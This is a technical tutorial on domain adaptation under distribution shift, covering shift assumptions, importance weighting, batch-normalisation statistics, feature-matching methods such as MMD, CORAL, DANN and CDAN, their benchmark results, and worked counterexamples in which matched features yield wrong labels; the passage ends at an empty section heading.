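# Feature matching and batch-statistics adaptation under distribution shift: how they are done, what they assume and when they help

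## The problem and the assumptions that make it solvable

Domain adaptation studies how to use a model on data distributed differently from its training data. Ordinary supervised learning assumes the two distributions are the same, so a classifier that does well on held-out examples will do as well on new ones, up to sampling error. This no longer holds when the distribution changes, which happens often, for example when a hospital buys new scanners, the season changes which diseases are common, or customers move. Labelling new data each time is slow and expensive, so researchers have studied for decades what can be done with old labelled data and new unlabelled data.

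Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a typical case. In August a team trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using the previous year's images and the physicians' diagnoses. In that training set 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for some months the classifier flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%. The classifier hasn't changed, so the images must have, and it may no longer be accurate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 5%, because a classifier trained on data where pneumonia is rare will tend to predict "healthy" when an image is ambiguous. But that is an inference about what changed between August and January, and the team can't check it because the January images have no diagnoses.

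The distribution behind the August training set is the *source*, and the January distribution is the *target*. The August classifier, used unchanged in January, is the *source-only model*. Adaptation without target labels means changing that classifier, or training a new one, using only the labelled August images and the unlabelled January images. The result has to outperform the source-only model, which requires no extra computation.

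### Four ways in which source and target can differ

The input (the X-ray) is $x$, the label (pneumonia or not) is $y$, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the source and target probabilities. The joint distribution factorises in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x)$ and $p(x,y) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$. Most shift assumptions keep one factor the same in the source and target and allow the other to differ.

| Shift | What may change | What stays the same |
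|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, $p(x)$ | the label given the input: $p_s(y\|x) = p_t(y\|x)$ |
| Label shift | the class proportions, $p(y)$ | the inputs within each class: $p_s(x\|y) = p_t(x\|y)$ |
| Relaxed label shift | $p(y)$ arbitrarily, $p(x\|y)$ a little | $p(x\|y)$ to within a small distance |
| Conditional shift | the inputs within a class: $p_s(x\|y) \neq p_t(x\|y)$ | nothing, unless one adds a further restriction |

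A biased sample can produce covariate shift. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the example of a pollster who stands on a city's main square and asks people whether the city is overpopulated. People from the centre are over-represented. If people at a given distance from the centre hold the same views whether or not the pollster meets them, the sample differs from the city only in $p(x)$, where $x$ is distance from the centre.

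Label shift fits an outbreak. More patients have pneumonia, but an infected lung looks in January as it did in August. The assumption is easy to break, even here. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, a benchmark study of adaptation methods, point to COVID-19: while the share of positive cases rose and fell, treatment protocols, the age of the infected and the virus itself changed too. Hence relaxed label shift, which they write as

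$$\max_y \mathcal{D}\big(p_s(x|y),\, p_t(x|y)\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is some distance between distributions and $\epsilon$ is small. The class proportions can go anywhere. With $\epsilon = 0$ this is label shift again.

A new scanner is a case of conditional shift because the same lungs, ill or healthy, give different images. Papers define the term differently, however. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses it only when $p(x|y)$ changes and $p(y)$ stays fixed, and uses "generalised target shift" when both change. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) uses "conditional shift" for a change in $p(y|x)$, which it also calls concept shift. Comparing papers by their formulas is therefore safer than comparing them by the terms they use.

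The choice between these assumptions depends mostly on background knowledge about causes. Lipton and colleagues, following Schölkopf and others, observe that covariate shift suits problems where one predicts effects from causes, and label shift suits problems where one predicts causes from effects. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift suits diagnosis. If the only input were a cough, $p(\text{pneumonia}|\text{cough})$ would rise in a pneumonia epidemic, and the covariate shift assumption would be false. Causal knowledge is only a guide, because, as *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* notes, assumptions about either conditional distribution cannot be verified in practice.

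### One set of unlabelled data, several answers

Suppose half the patients in the source data are ill, and a blood marker is present in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. In the target data, the marker is present in 68% of patients, but nobody knows who is ill. The problem is to estimate what share of the target patients are ill.

Under label shift, the marker is still present in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. If $\pi$ is the share of ill patients, then $0.8\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.68$, which gives $\pi = 0.8$.

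Under covariate shift, the chance of illness given the marker is the same as in the source. Because half the source patients were ill, that chance is 80% with the marker and 20% without. The share of ill patients is then $0.68 \times 0.8 + 0.32 \times 0.2 = 0.608$, about 61%.

Or suppose the class proportions stayed the same, but the laboratory switched to a more sensitive test that raises the marker rate by 18 percentage points in both groups. This is a conditional shift, and the answer is 50%.

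| What happened | Share ill | Marker rate, ill | Marker rate, healthy | Chance of illness with marker | Chance of illness without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 80% | 80% | 20% | 94% | 50% |
| Covariate shift | 61% | 89% | 35% | 80% | 20% |
| More sensitive test | 50% | 98% | 38% | 72% | 3% |

All three rows reproduce the 68% exactly. Testing a million more target patients would only make the 68% estimate more precise. Without any assumptions, the share of ill patients could be anything from none to all. A patient without the marker is about equally likely to be ill or healthy in the first row, and almost certainly healthy in the third.

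Under relaxed label shift, if the marker rate within each group may differ from its source value by up to five percentage points, the share of ill patients lies between 72% and 88%. In this example, a modest violation of label shift therefore adds only modest uncertainty to the estimate, provided someone can justify the five-point limit.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that even someone who knows $p_s(x,y)$ and $p_t(x)$ exactly can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift single out one $p_t(y|x)$. They illustrate this with a version of the marker example that has two bell curves in place of the marker. Covariate shift and label shift both fit the data but imply different error rates. Their claim that the two error rates differ for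 every classifier is too strong, because one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. With the right sign, the two terms can cancel, as they do in the marker example for the rule "ill if and only if the marker is present", which is right for 80% of patients in every row of the table. The main result still holds because it needs only one classifier whose error depends on the row, such as the rule "everyone is ill", which is right for 80%, 61% or 50% of patients. The row also affects who should be treated. A clinic that treats anyone with at least a 30% chance of illness should treat everybody in the first row and only marker-positive patients in the other two.

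### A method derived from an assumption: importance weighting

Importance weighting shows what it looks like when a method follows from its assumption. The aim is a classifier $h$ with a low average loss on the target, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Target labels are missing, so one rewrites the target average as an average over the source:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p_s}\left[\frac{p_t(x,y)}{p_s(x,y)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p_s}\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\right].$$

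The first step is an identity wherever the ratio exists. The second uses the covariate shift assumption that $p(y|x)$ is the same in the source and target, so when each joint distribution is written as $p(y|x)\,p(x)$, that factor cancels. This leaves the weight $w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, which involves no labels and can be estimated from the two sets of inputs. One then trains as usual, with each source example's loss multiplied by its weight.

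In the marker example, patients with the marker get the weight $0.68/0.5 = 1.36$ and patients without it get $0.32/0.5 = 0.64$. Of 100 source patients, 40 are ill with the marker and 10 are ill without it, so the weighted number of ill patients is $40 \times 1.36 + 10 \times 0.64 = 60.8$, which matches the covariate-shift answer.

Under label shift, $p(x|y)$ cancels and the weight is $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, which here is 1.6 for the ill and 0.4 for the healthy. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that the target's input distribution is known under covariate shift, whereas its class proportions are unknown under label shift. They have to be estimated from the unlabelled data with a calculation like the one for $\pi$ above.

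*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) notes that under covariate shift, a source-trained classifier gives valid predictions on the target without any change. In the second row of the table, the source model's 80% and 20% are still correct. Weighting helps when the model is too simple to get $p(y|x)$ right everywhere. For example, a straight line can't fit a curved relationship well everywhere, but weighting makes it fit more closely where the target data lie.

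The derivation also assumes overlapping support, meaning that the source has data wherever the target does ($p_s(x) > 0$ whenever $p_t(x) > 0$). Otherwise the weight divides by zero, and there is no source example to reweight. Label shift requires a milder condition, that every class in the target also occurs in the source.

Overlap on paper is not enough either. Kouw and Loog take a source with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 and a target with the same mean and a larger variance. Both cover the whole real line. Yet once the target's variance exceeds 2, the variance of the weights is infinite. In a finite sample, one source example then tends to get an enormous weight and the rest almost none, and the classifier effectively trains on a single point. (Even covariate shift and similar input distributions together do not guarantee that adaptation can succeed, by a theorem of Ben-David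 and others that *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) cites.)

These problems are worse with images. A collection of product photographs contains almost no clip art, so there are no usable importance weights for adapting a classifier from one to the other. Much of the interest in other methods comes from cases like this.

### What makes a method a heuristic

A method is *faithful* to an assumption if it gives the right answer, with enough data, whenever the assumption holds. Importance weighting is faithful to covariate shift with overlapping support. The label-shift estimator of Lipton and colleagues is faithful to label shift. They prove that it converges to the true class proportions if every target class occurs in the source and the classifier's confusion matrix (its table of predicted against true classes) is invertible. A faithful method can still give wrong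 answers when its assumption fails. For example, the estimator will return class proportions for images from a new scanner, but there is no reason to trust them, because a new scanner can change how images of each class look, and label shift assumes that this stays the same.

In this literature, a *heuristic* is a method that people keep because it raises benchmark scores. Either it has no stated assumption under which it is correct, or it has one that nobody has checked for the shifts at hand. Many heuristics work, but it is hard to know whether one will work on a new shift because there is no condition to check.

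Feature matching trains a network so that its internal features have the same distribution in source and target. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) gives something like a stated assumption for this method, which it calls domain invariance, that some transformation of the features eliminates the discrepancy between the two domains. Such a transformation may not exist for, say, tumour slides from two hospitals, and if it does, training may not find it.

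We could infer the conditions a method needs from its benchmark scores if we knew what kinds of shift the benchmarks contain, but nobody has described those shifts well enough. The dataset pairs in common use include product photographs and clip art of the same objects, satellite images from different years, and tissue slides from different hospitals. RLSbench (Garg et al.) uses such pairs and assumes that $p(x|y)$ changes only a little between them. It concedes that "we lack a rigorous characterization" of the sense in which this is so, and that a small $\epsilon$ is hard to verify with finite samples. Most of the popular benchmarks also have little or no change in class proportions, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a method will work when those proportions do change, as when pneumonia cases rise in January.

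### Batch normalisation: two learned numbers and two measured ones

The other common remedy works on a component that many image networks already contain. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. A batch-normalisation layer takes each channel of its input (in an image network, one feature map, such as the response to a particular kind of edge) and computes

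$$\mathrm{BN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ of relaxed label shift. The scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ are learned by gradient descent, together with the network's other weights, to reduce the loss on labelled data. The mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ are measured without labels, as averages over the values that pass through the channel.

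During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for each mini-batch, the small group of examples that the network processes in one step. In an image network it pools all positions in the feature map, so a batch of 32 images with 14 by 14 maps gives 6,272 values per channel. After training, Ioffe and Szegedy replace the batch statistics with fixed values that describe the source, averaged over many training batches, so that the output for one image does not depend on the others in its batch.

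With all four numbers fixed, the layer applies a straight-line function to each channel, with slope $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ and intercept $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$. Take a channel with $\mu = 10$, $\sigma = 2$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and ignore $\epsilon$. An input of 12 is one standard deviation above the mean and comes out as 2. If a new scanner adds 4 to everything in that channel, the same tissue gives 16, which comes out as 5, and the next layer receives a value that may have been rare in training. Measuring $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ again on unlabelled target images changes each channel's slope and intercept without changing any learned weights.

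The term "internal covariate shift", in the subtitle of the batch normalization paper, is easily confused with covariate shift. Ioffe and Szegedy use it for the change in a layer's inputs *during training*, as the weights of earlier layers change. The term doesn't refer to a source and a target, or to whether $p(y|x)$ stays the same between them.

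## Training a network so that source and target features match

A neural network classifier has two parts. The feature extractor $f$ turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, its features, and a smaller classifier $g$, often a single layer, turns the features into class probabilities. If images from two scanners look different but their features have the same distribution, $g$ receives the same kind of input from both. Feature matching trains $f$ to bring this about, by minimising

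$$\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s} \ell\big(g(f(x_i^s)),\,y_i^s\big) \;+\; \lambda\, D\big(f(X_s),\,f(X_t)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the $n_s$ labelled source examples. The second is a distance $D$ between the source features and the target features, which needs no labels. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the source-only model.

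Sun and Saenko (2016) point out in *Deep CORAL* that a network trained only to minimise the distance $D$ could map every image to the same point, which would make $D$ zero but leave the classes indistinguishable. The classification loss prevents this collapse, but it uses only source labels.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

If two distributions are the same, every function has the same average under both. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap between the two averages over a restricted class of functions. A kernel $k(a,b)$, which measures how similar two feature vectors are, defines that class and also removes the need to search through it:

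$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_s,z_s') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z_t,z_t') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_s,z_t).$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_s'$ are the features of two source examples drawn independently, and $z_t$ and $z_t'$ are those of two target examples. The formula adds the average similarity within the source to the average similarity within the target, then subtracts twice the average similarity between source and target. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate from data, which averages over all pairs except those that compare an example with itself.

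The kernel determines which differences between the distributions MMD can detect. With the linear kernel $k(a,b) = a^\top b$, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two means, so it misses every other difference. The usual alternative is the Gaussian kernel, $k(a,b) = \exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists it among the *characteristic* kernels, for which MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In a finite sample, however, the estimate is close to zero whatever the data if the bandwidth $\sigma$ is so small that no two examples count as similar, or so large that they all do. A common choice of $\sigma$, according to *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026), is the median of all pairwise distances.

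Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, built MMD into a deep network called DAN. They used a weighted average of several kernels, because different kernels emphasise different statistics of the features. To reduce computation, they also replaced the average over all pairs with one over groups of two source and two target examples. For 64 images from each domain, this takes 128 kernel evaluations instead of 8,128, but the estimate is noisier.

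### CORAL

Sun and Saenko's distance, CORAL (for "correlation alignment"), compares covariance matrices. The matrix $C_s$ holds the variance of each source feature and the covariance of each pair of features, and $C_t$ holds the same for the target. With $d$ features, the loss is

$$D_{\mathrm{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_s - C_t\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Computing it takes a few lines of code and involves no kernel or bandwidth. The means don't appear in this formula, so anyone who wants to match them as well must add a term such as the squared distance between the means.

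Suppose a network has one feature. Half the source patients are healthy, with feature value $-1$, and half are ill, with value $1$, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The classifier labels a patient ill if the feature is positive. With a new scanner, the value is 3 for healthy patients and 7 for ill patients, again in equal numbers. The same $f$ processes both kinds of image, but it can learn to process them differently because the two kinds are distinguishable. For example, it could leave values below 2 unchanged and rescale the others.

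| Target features | Mean | Variance | Squared gap in means | CORAL loss | MMD² (Gaussian, $\sigma=1$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted: healthy 3, ill 7 | 5 | 4 | 25 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Halved: healthy 1.5, ill 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 6.25 | 0 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Halved, minus 2.5: healthy −1, ill 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Halved, sign flipped, plus 2.5: healthy 1, ill −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

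Halving the target values brings the CORAL loss to zero, but the classifier still classifies every patient as ill because the mean is off by 2.5. Adding a term that matches the means fixes this, but the loss is then the same for the last two rows. In the last row, the target features have exactly the source distribution, yet every diagnosis is wrong. No distance between feature distributions can distinguish these two rows, because they differ only in which patients are ill.

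Matching the mean and variance can also leave the shape of the distribution unmatched. Suppose the target features take the values $-2$, $0$ and $2$ in one eighth, three quarters and one eighth of patients. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, as in the source, so the CORAL loss and the gap in means are both zero, although source and target have no values in common. Three quarters of the target patients lie exactly on the classifier's boundary. The Gaussian MMD² is 0.15, so it does reflect the difference.

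### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, let a second network measure the distance. This *discriminator*, $d$, receives a feature vector and estimates the probability that it came from the target. If source and target features have the same distribution, and the batch contains equally many of each, no discriminator can do better than answer 50% every time. The method, DANN, trains all three parts on

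$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{d}\;\; L_y(f,g) - \lambda\, L_d(f,d),$$

where $L_y$ is the classification loss on the source and $L_d$ is the discriminator's loss on both domains. An error bound for domain adaptation motivated this objective. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch, half from the source and half from the target, and compute the features.
2. Compute $L_y$ on the source half and $L_d$ on the whole batch.
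3. Change $g$ to lower $L_y$, and change $d$ to lower $L_d$.
4. Change $f$ to lower $L_y$ and to *raise* $L_d$. With learning rate $\mu$ and the extractor's weights $\theta_f$, the update is $\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\partial L_y/\partial\theta_f - \lambda\,\partial L_d/\partial\theta_f\right)$.

Only the minus sign inside the brackets differs from ordinary training. Ganin and colleagues implement it with a *gradient reversal layer* between $f$ and $d$. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative number during backpropagation, so standard software can perform all the updates in one pass. After training, one discards the discriminator and uses $g(f(x))$ on the target.

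### Showing the discriminator the class predictions

In a good classifier, the features form clusters, roughly one per class. A discriminator that receives only the features may not detect when the network has matched some clusters but not others. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) therefore gives it the class predictions too. The paper's method, CDAN, multiplies every feature by every class probability and feeds the discriminator the resulting table, $f(x) \otimes g(f(x))$. With 256 features and 31 classes, the table has 7,936 entries. If a table has more than 4,096 entries, CDAN replaces it with a shorter random projection of it.

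When the predictions are certain, the average of this table contains, for each class, the mean features of the images predicted to be in that class, multiplied by the class's share. Even a simple discriminator can then compare source and target class by class. Long and colleagues omit the shares from their formula, but if a class is more common in the target, the average table differs between domains even when the class looks the same in both. Simply appending the predictions to the features worked poorly in their tests on two pairs of domains.

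CDAN does not solve the swapped-class problem in the table above. The discriminator receives predicted classes, and the classifier predicts "ill" for the value 1 in both domains. More generally, $g$ computes its probabilities from the features, so if the features have the same distribution in source and target, the joint distribution of features and predictions is also the same. With an unlimited discriminator, DANN and CDAN would therefore allow the same solutions. Any advantage of CDAN must come from how a limited discriminator affects training.

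A variant, CDAN+E, gives more weight to images with confident predictions. Each image's weight is $1 + e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of its predicted probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. The weight is 2 when the network is fully certain and, with 31 classes, about 1.03 when it is completely uncertain. Long and colleagues found that $e^{-H}$ was near 1 for correct predictions and much smaller for wrong ones. The weighting helps less when the network is confidently wrong.

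### Layer, weight, batches and discriminator

Users of these methods have to choose which layers to match. DAN starts from AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Long and colleagues froze the first three layers, fine-tuned the next two on the source and matched the features of the last three, because earlier research had shown that early layers compute general features, such as edges, while late layers specialise in the training data. Sun and Saenko matched only the final layer, which has 31 outputs. This suits CORAL because a 31-by-31 covariance matrix has 496 distinct entries. The covariance matrix of a layer with 2,048 features has about two million, far too many to estimate from a batch of 128 images.

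For the weight $\lambda$, Sun and Saenko chose a value at which the classification loss and the CORAL loss were about equal at the end of training. Ganin and colleagues raised the weight gradually, with

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The weight is 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. An untrained discriminator gives nearly random gradients, and the schedule keeps them away from the features at first. The discriminator itself learns at full weight from the start, so that it keeps pace with the classifier. CDAN uses the same schedule. Ganin and colleagues did not tune it.

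Batches usually contain equal numbers of source and target examples, because otherwise a discriminator can exceed 50% accuracy by always predicting the domain with more examples. Small batches are also noisy. With 64 images per domain and 31 classes, each class appears about twice, so even two batches from the same domain differ noticeably in their class mix. Larger batches reduce this noise, but not a real difference in class proportions between the domains.

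The discriminator has to be flexible enough to detect the differences that matter. In the example with the values $-2$, $0$ and $2$, logistic regression on the feature would predict 50% for every input, because the two domains have the same mean, while a network with a hidden layer could separate the domains perfectly. The theory behind DANN also requires the discriminator to be at least as flexible as the classifier. Ganin and colleagues used two hidden layers of 1,024 units for most images and one of 100 units for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), and called these choices arbitrary. If the domains are very different, the discriminator can separate them with such high confidence early in training that its gradients nearly vanish. Ganin and colleagues mention that a remedy from generative adversarial networks, a different loss for the adversarial part, applies directly.

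### What the original papers found

In the best-known DANN experiment, the source is MNIST and the target is MNIST-M, which Ganin and colleagues made by blending MNIST digits with patches of colour photographs. People can still read the digits easily, but a network trained on plain backgrounds has trouble. The table gives the percentage of target images classified correctly.

| Source → target | Source-only | DANN | Trained on target labels |
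|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.25 | 76.66 | 95.96 |
| Synthetic digits → street-view house numbers (SVHN) | 86.74 | 91.09 | 92.20 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.90 | 73.85 | 99.42 |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 79.00 | 88.65 | 99.80 |

MNIST-M is a favourable case. Its digits come from MNIST, so each image keeps its label and only the background and colours change.

DANN failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN. The source-only model classified about 25% of the house numbers correctly, and adaptation did not improve on this. Ganin and colleagues knew of no unsupervised method that succeeded in this direction. They suggest that the starting features explain why the two directions differ. The two domains overlapped considerably in the features of a network trained on the varied SVHN images, but were well separated in those of a network trained on MNIST.

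The gains were also small outside images. On Amazon reviews, where the task is to predict whether a review is favourable, DANN beat the same network without adaptation on nine of twelve pairs of product categories, tied on one and lost on two. The average gain was 0.2 percentage points.

For photographs of objects, researchers mostly compare methods on Office-31 (31 classes; images from Amazon, a webcam and a digital camera) and Office-Home (65 classes; art, clip art, product photographs and everyday photographs). Long and colleagues reported these average accuracies in 2017, all with the network ResNet-50:

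| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 76.1 | 46.1 |
| DAN | 80.4 | 56.3 |
| DANN | 82.2 | 57.6 |
| CDAN | 86.6 | 63.8 |
| CDAN+E | 87.7 | 65.8 |

Every method beats the source-only model on average, but not on every pair. On ImageCLEF-DA, another benchmark in the same paper, DAN lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 82.2% for one pair of photo collections.

Small differences between methods in benchmark tables mean little. Sun and Saenko reported 72.1% for Deep CORAL on Office-31 with an AlexNet-type network, against 70.1% for the source-only model and 71.3% for DAN, which they restricted to a single layer for a like-for-like comparison. The CDAN paper reports the same source-only score but 72.9% for DAN, which would put DAN ahead of Deep CORAL. Researchers also commonly train on all the unlabelled target images and then test on the same ones, so the scores don't show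 how well an adapted model handles new target images.

### How failure shows in training

Falling source accuracy is the easiest warning sign to see, and it suggests that $\lambda$ is too large and the network is discarding information it needs for classification. If the discriminator can still separate the domains almost perfectly, the features do not match, and the adapted model may be no better than the source-only one.

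A discriminator at 50% accuracy is harder to interpret. The features may match, but the discriminator may also be too weak or poorly trained, or the features may have collapsed. To rule out a poorly trained discriminator, one can freeze the features, train a new, stronger discriminator on them and measure its error $\epsilon$ on held-out examples. Ganin and colleagues report this error as the *proxy A-distance*, $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the new discriminator is at chance and 2 when it makes no errors. Long and colleagues warn that the two distributions may still differ even when the discriminator is at chance.

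A discriminator at chance also doesn't show that the predicted labels are correct. In the example with the swapped classes, every discriminator is at chance and every label is wrong. Accuracy on the target can also improve when the domains become easier to tell apart than they were in the raw data, as happened on the Amazon reviews with an earlier method based on denoising autoencoders.

Target accuracy can also fall late in training, and the fall can't be seen without target labels. Ganin and colleagues, who had those labels, found that target accuracy declined slightly while source accuracy was still rising on all three pairs of Office domains they tested. The decline was much larger without the discriminator.

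### Current uses

Researchers still use feature matching, often as one component of a larger system, and object detection is a major application. A detector for street scenes has to locate and classify the cars and pedestrians in an image, and fog or a different city can make both tasks harder. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) survey the methods in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* and conclude that matching features is not enough for detection. Many detectors first propose candidate boxes and then classify them. If no box covers a pedestrian in the fog, better features in the classification stage cannot recover that pedestrian. Matching whole images can also make foreground and background more alike, which harms detection. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that if one city has more pedestrians than the other, methods that ignore the classes when matching can do worse than no adaptation.

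CDAN is also used on data other than photographs. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to recognising kinds of places from sound recordings made on different devices. The paper claims that CDAN reduces the discrepancy between devices more effectively than DANN and generalises better to the target device. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses CDAN with entropy weighting on quantum data. It repeats the 2017 argument that matching the overall feature distribution can be insufficient when the data form several clusters.

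New methods for the standard image benchmarks also keep the adversarial term. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine it with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered copies of one image similar features and different images different ones. They then freeze the features and train the classifier on source labels. They claim "clear transfer gains", but the version built on a vision transformer beats the plain transformer on only four of six Office-31 pairs and five of six Office-Home pairs. They also prove that the best classifier for the source is the best for the target, assuming that the features have the same distribution in both domains and that the label given the features is the same in both. The adversarial term is meant to produce the first condition, but neither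 the training nor the discriminator can test the second without target labels.

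## Why matched features can still give wrong labels

DANN's training objective comes from an error bound that Ben-David and others proved for problems with two classes. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the version from 2010. Let $R_s(h)$ and $R_t(h)$ be the shares of source and target examples that a classifier $h$ gets wrong, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training could produce. Apart from a term for sampling error, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

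$$R_t(h) \;\le\; R_s(h) \;+\; \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_s,p_t) \;+\; \lambda^*, \qquad \lambda^* = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_s(h')+R_t(h')\big].$$

The source error $R_s(h)$ is easy to estimate from labelled source data.

The *divergence* $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can differ between source and target inputs. For example, two classifiers might disagree on 10% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, a difference of 20 percentage points. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, so it lies between 0 and 2. It can be estimated without labels by training a discriminator to separate source from target inputs, as is done for the proxy A-distance. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees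 for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, caution that such approximations underestimate the divergence. A discriminator may miss the largest difference, and a bound computed with too small a divergence is not guaranteed to hold.

The *best joint error* $\lambda^*$ (unrelated to the training weight $\lambda$) is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. Redko and colleagues describe it as a measure of the capacity to adapt. Computing it requires target labels.

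The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda^*$.

1. On the target, $h$ is wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. So $R_t(h)$ is at most $R_t(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$.
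3. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $R_s(h)+R_s(h^*)$.

Adding these up gives the bound.

Feature matching applies the bound to features instead of raw inputs. The classification loss lowers the source error, and the distance term lowers the divergence. But $\lambda^*$ is now the lowest joint error of any classifier that receives only the features, so it changes whenever the feature extractor changes, and nothing in the training objective keeps it low. For MNIST and MNIST-M, $\lambda^*$ is probably close to zero for the images, since people can read both, but that doesn't show it is low for the features. When the classes are swapped, as in the previous section, no classifier on the features could label both domains correctly.

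### A perfect match that gets every target label wrong

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a one-dimensional input $x$. In the source, $x$ is uniform on $(-1,0)$, and the label is 1 above $-\tfrac12$ and 0 below. In the target, $x$ is uniform on $(1,2)$, and the label is 1 below $\tfrac32$ and 0 above. The rule "1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$" makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda^*=0$.

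Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source value and subtract 1 from every target value. One function can do both, because the source values are all negative and the target values all positive. The features are then uniform on $(0,1)$ in both domains, a perfect match by any distance. But a feature of 0.8 means label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and the labels conflict in the same way at every other value. Whatever a classifier predicts at a given feature is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so for every classifier

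$$R_s + R_t = 1.$$

A classifier with 5% source error has 95% target error, and more training on the source makes the target worse.

A different extractor solves the problem by reflecting the target values, sending $x$ to $2-x$, while still adding 1 to the source values. The target features are again uniform on $(0,1)$, and features with label 1 now lie above $\tfrac12$ in both domains. The table shows the bound for all three cases, with intervals as $\mathcal{H}$ and a classifier that makes no source errors.

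| Features | Source error | Half the divergence | Best joint error | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, rule "1 above −½" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Source plus 1, target minus 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Source plus 1, target reflected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting 1 from the target values removes the divergence but raises the best joint error by the same amount, so the bound is no lower than before. Unlike the divergence, the best joint error can't be estimated without target labels, so the last two rows look identical to anyone who doesn't have them.

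The class proportions are 50/50 in both domains, so label shift does not contribute to this failure. The covariate shift assumption holds for the raw inputs, since one rule is correct everywhere, but it fails for the features in the second row. Breitholtz and Johansson warn more generally that covariate shift in the inputs does not guarantee covariate shift in a learned representation.

### The joint error of trained features

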